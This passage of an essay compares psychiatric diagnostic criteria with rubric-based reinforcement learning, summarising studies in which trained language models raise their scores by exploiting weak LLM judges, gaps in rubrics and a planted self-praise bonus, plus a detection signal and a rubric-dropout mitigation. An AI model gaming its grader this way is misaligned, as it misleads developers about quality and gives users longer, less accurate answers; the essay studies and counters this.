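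DSM-IV did warn readers not to assume that each disorder had sharp boundaries, or that all patients with the same diagnosis were alike in every important way. Stein (2010), in *What is a mental/psychiatric disorder*, quotes the manual's general discussion of mental disorder, which lists notions such as distress and disability and calls each a useful indicator that is not equivalent to the concept. Hyman thought such warnings protected few users, if they read them at all.

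Kendler gives four reasons why the constitutive view spread anyway. The criteria were official, psychiatrists had invested heavily in a successful manual, and nobody knew the bodily causes of the disorders. The fourth reason is that psychiatric criteria mostly describe things that make patients miserable, so it is easy to take them for the illness itself. Other doctors often rely on signs that matter little in themselves, such as the small white spots inside the mouth that precede a measles rash, and nobody mistakes those for the disease. Rubric items are easy to mistake for quality itself, because most of them describe things worth having in an answer.

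In *DSM and the Death of Phenomenology in America* (2007), the psychiatrist Nancy Andreasen complained that the manual had damaged teaching. Phenomenology here means the close description of what patients experience. She worried that students learned the listed symptoms and neglected the rest. A student trained this way might never ask a depressed patient whether the world seems unreal. Nesse and Stein say other teachers report the same problem. These are teachers' impressions, though, and none of these articles measures what students knew before and after 1980.

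Kendler himself sets out a reasonable reply in defense of DSM-III. Since 1980 the manual has described "associated features" of each disorder that are not among its criteria. A clinician can use the criteria to decide on treatment or a referral, then put them aside and examine the patient fully. On this account, teachers and clinicians who stop at the criteria are at fault. Nesse and Stein add that researchers could discover many of the manual's supposed failures, such as patients qualifying for several diagnoses at once, only because they had explicit criteria. Kendler also considers the criteria immensely beneficial, and objects only to mistaking them for the disorders themselves.

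### Rubric items that define success

A rubric author has more freedom than a psychiatrist because an overseer can decide that some things count as part of success. If a user asks for fewer than 200 words, staying under that limit is part of doing what the user asked. Other items only indicate quality. For example, a medical rubric may reward a differential diagnosis, which is a list of conditions that could explain the symptoms. An answer could satisfy that item by listing six irrelevant conditions, without showing any sound reasoning.

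A rubric author can check whether an item defines a requirement or is only a sign of quality by showing the overseer an answer that seems to be misgraded under the item. The item defines a requirement if the overseer keeps it anyway, and is only a sign if the overseer would rather change it.

| Item | Awkward answer | Likely response of the overseer |
|---|---|---|
| Stays under 200 words, as the user asked | An excellent answer of 230 words | Keeps the item, because the answer ignored the request |
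| Asks the baby's age | Gives separate advice for each age group | Changes the item, because the parent got what they needed |
| Cites a source | Cites an article that does not exist | Changes the item to require a real source |
| Gives the number of the hospital's nurse line, as hospital policy requires | Sends the parent straight to the emergency department | Depends on whether the hospital is checking compliance or good advice |

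The nurse line item defines compliance with the policy, but it is only a sign that the parent received useful help.

Item A of the fever rubric, the warning about urgent care, is harder to classify. It is a sign of quality that every good answer must show, but it looks like part of the definition because a children's doctor would probably reject any answer without it. The doctor insists on it because young babies can become dangerously ill very quickly. If research showed that babies of ten weeks could safely wait, the doctor would rewrite the item, whereas no medical discovery could change whether an answer has fewer than 200 words. The rubric author should make Item A compulsory, but an answer can still meet it and leave the parent confused.

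Even a rubric item that defines a requirement covers only that requirement, so a 190-word answer can meet a length limit and still be terrible. The people who tested EvalGen treated most of their criteria as signs of quality, since they rewrote them after seeing outputs that the criteria handled badly.

### Gains that exploit a weak judge

Rubric-based reinforcement learning in practice treats the criteria as the definition of quality, because it reinforces whatever raises the score, whether or not the answer improves. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Mahmoud, Rezaei et al., 2026) distinguishes two ways the score can rise without better answers. The judge may accept criteria that the answer does not meet, or the judge may be right about every criterion while the rubric leaves out something important.

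They trained a small open model, Qwen2.5-7B, on medical and science questions. The judge during training was either GPT-4o-mini, a cheap and fairly weak model, or the stronger GPT-OSS-120B. A panel of three more capable models from different companies graded the same answers against the same rubrics but had no influence on training. Every 25 steps, the researchers looked at items that the training judge had newly started to mark as met and calculated

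exploitation rate = weight of new credits that all three panel models reject ÷ weight of all new credits

| | Weak judge | Strong judge |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement with the panel before training, medical | 83% | 92% |
| Agreement with the panel before training, science | 76% | 92% |
| Exploitation rate, medical | 39%, rising to 65% | 15% to 21% |
| Exploitation rate, science | 63%, rising to 75% | 19% to 28% |

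With the weak judge, the training score kept climbing while the panel's score leveled off. By the end, the panel unanimously rejected about two-thirds of the new credits on medical questions. The 83% agreement figure was a poor indicator of this problem because the researchers had calculated it on answers from the untrained model, and training then favored the kinds of answers that the judge misgraded.

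The rise in the rate is better evidence of exploitation than its level, because any judge that makes random mistakes will newly accept some items wrongly, even if the model has learned nothing. The strong judge's rate had no upward trend, so it may reflect ordinary errors more than exploitation.

The researchers sorted 53,447 wrongly credited items by the judge's mistake. The examples below apply their categories to the fever question.

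| Mistake | Share | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Accepting part of a requirement | 36.0% | The item asks how to take a temperature and what counts as a fever, and the answer explains only the first |
| Treating something implied as stated | 34.6% | "Keep a close eye on her" passes as advice to get urgent care |
| Matching too loosely | 29.4% | A general remark about doctors passes as advice to see one today |

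The weak judge made about seven times as many of these mistakes as the strong one, but the mix of types was nearly the same. A better judge therefore reduces the number of mistakes without changing which types are most common.

Developers rarely have three expensive models to spare for checking, so Mahmoud and colleagues also tried a warning sign that needs no judge. They showed the model the rubric, had it write answers, and then calculated how likely it would be to write those same answers without the rubric:

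gap = average of log p(answer | question) − log p(answer | question and rubric)

The gap, averaged per token (a word or part of a word), is usually negative and approaches zero as the model learns to write without seeing the rubric what it would write if shown it. In the weak-judge runs, the gap stopped improving within 100 training steps of when the panel's score peaked, while the training judge's score kept rising. A developer can therefore use the gap to decide when to stop training, but not to detect a bad rubric, because it compares the model's answers only with answers written to satisfy that rubric.

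In this work, the untrained model scored 0.75 with the panel on medical questions when it could read the rubric, which was higher than the trained model scored at any point without it. Much of the score evidently depended on knowing what to mention.

A controlled experiment supports the claim that a judge's weaknesses cause this behavior. In *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026) planted a known weakness in the reward by adding 0.5 whenever an answer had an irrelevant feature, such as self-praise. The model learned to exploit the bonus in six of eight runs. On HealthBench, it scored 42.8 before training and 47.4 after training without a bonus, but 36.1 after training with the bonus for self-praise.

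The model began exploiting a bonus sooner when the feature it rewarded already tended to accompany good answers. The researchers measured this association with an odds ratio, which is 1 if the feature is equally common in good and bad answers and lower if it is more common in bad ones. On HealthBench questions, exploitation began at step 460 for a feature with an odds ratio of 0.57, at step 91 for one at 0.91 and at step 68 for one at 1.02. The order was the same on a second dataset. There were only six runs, but the pattern suggests that the signs rubric authors naturally choose, those that accompany good answers, are also the ones a model exploits soonest.

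### Gains that exploit gaps in the rubric

A stronger judge cannot penalize faults that the rubric omits. The fever rubric has no item against false statements about the causes of fever, so an answer could include ten such statements and still earn every point.

Mahmoud and colleagues tested for such gaps in the medical model they had trained with the strong judge. The three panel models compared its answers with the untrained model's. They preferred the trained model on 85.8% of questions when they used the rubric, but preferred the untrained one on 78.4% when they didn't. On a scale from 1 to 7, training had raised completeness by 1.07 points but lowered factual correctness by 0.85, relevance by 1.10 and conciseness by 2.91. This fits the earlier finding that training on a weighted sum made medical answers less appropriate.

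The rubrics probably explain this. About 90% of their weight rewarded the presence of something, such as a fact, a disclaimer or a heading. Less than 9% depended on whether claims were true or whether the answer avoided a fault. During training, the share of presence items that answers met rose from 27.6% to 42.5%, while the share of truth and fault-avoidance items they met fell from 51.6% to 49.6%. Rubric authors can list what a good answer should mention, but not every way an answer might mislead or ramble.

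However, the comparison without the rubric also used criteria. The models were instructed to score conciseness and relevance, count false claims, and rate a long answer with several errors below a short, accurate one. Those instructions were bound to count against the trained model, whose answers had become 2.8 times as long. They seem sensible, but they are another standard that somebody chose, and no physician compared the answers. The researchers also ran each training setup only once and did not test whether adding rubric items that penalize errors would have prevented the decline.

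### Training on a changing part of the rubric

*Rubric Dropout* (Yang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) tries to make rubrics harder to exploit without rewriting them. At each training step, the method drops a random share of the rubric items from the reward calculation. It drops the same items for every answer to a given question, so the answers remain comparable. A trick that satisfies one item then raises the reward only some of the time, while an answer that is good in many respects should score well whichever items remain.

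The method makes sense only if the rubric items are signs of quality rather than its definition. If a user asked for a reply in Spanish, ignoring the language item half the time would reward some replies in the wrong language.

The researchers trained models with GPT-4o-mini as the judge and tested them on questions from other benchmarks, HealthBench Hard for medicine and ResearchQA for science. A stronger model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, graded the test answers. The table shows its scores for the largest trained model, with 8 billion parameters. The late scores are averages over steps 400 to 600.

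| Items ignored at each step | Medicine, best | Medicine, late | Science, best | Science, late |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 31.2 | 28.2 | 67.5 | 50.4 |
| About 30% | 30.9 | 29.2 | 69.4 | 56.8 |
| About 50% | 31.5 | 30.1 | 69.8 | 57.4 |

Without dropout, the stronger judge's score for the medical test answers peaked around step 240 and then fell, while the training judge's score for the same answers rose to 72. Late in training, the science answers were mostly repeated headings and placeholder lists, and all reached the maximum length.

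Dropout slowed the decline but did not stop it. Without dropout, the science score had fallen 21.5 points from its peak by step 600, compared with 16.4 points when half the items were ignored. The best scores with and without dropout hardly differed, so a developer who could use the stronger judge might gain more by stopping early. Ignoring 60% of the items was slightly worse than ignoring none, perhaps because too few remained to represent a good answer.

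Near-duplicate items weaken the method. If *r* items ask for much the same thing and the program drops each with probability *f*, it drops all of them only with probability

f^r

With three similar items and *f* at 0.5, the chance of dropping all three is 12.5%. So Yang and colleagues also tried dropping similar items as a group, which raises that chance to 50%. This further improved the stronger judge's scores for every model size in both subjects.

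The stronger judge also graded by a rubric, so these results mainly concern the first kind of exploitation. A model could score well with both judges and still write long, inaccurate answers if the test rubrics did not penalize them.

### Diagnosis under billing pressure

Psychiatric criteria also affect who gets paid. Nesse and Stein note that insurers, regulators and research funders came to require DSM diagnoses. An insurer can decide that meeting the criteria for major depression entitles a patient to coverage. The criteria then define who is entitled to coverage, even if they remain only signs of the illness.

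Aboraya and colleagues describe how institutions and financial incentives push clinicians toward diagnoses that pay more, and how a clinician who wants to help may choose a diagnosis that qualifies the patient for insurance or government assistance. If a patient has four of the five symptoms required for depression, the clinician has a reason to find a fifth. Recorded cases of depression would then rise without any change in the patients, much as a training score can rise without better answers.

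The comparison has an important weakness. In the billing case, the clinician is the grader and has a reason to give a false verdict, while the patient may have done nothing unusual. In rubric training, the judge gains nothing from its mistakes, but training shifts the answers toward ones that benefit from them.

The pressures also differ in strength. A clinician is restrained by other motives, such as professional standards and fear of an audit, and sees one patient at a time. Training has no such restraint unless the developer adds one, and it can reinforce the same trick across thousands of questions. Aboraya and colleagues do not estimate how often clinicians adjust a diagnosis for money, so the size of the effect in psychiatry is unknown.
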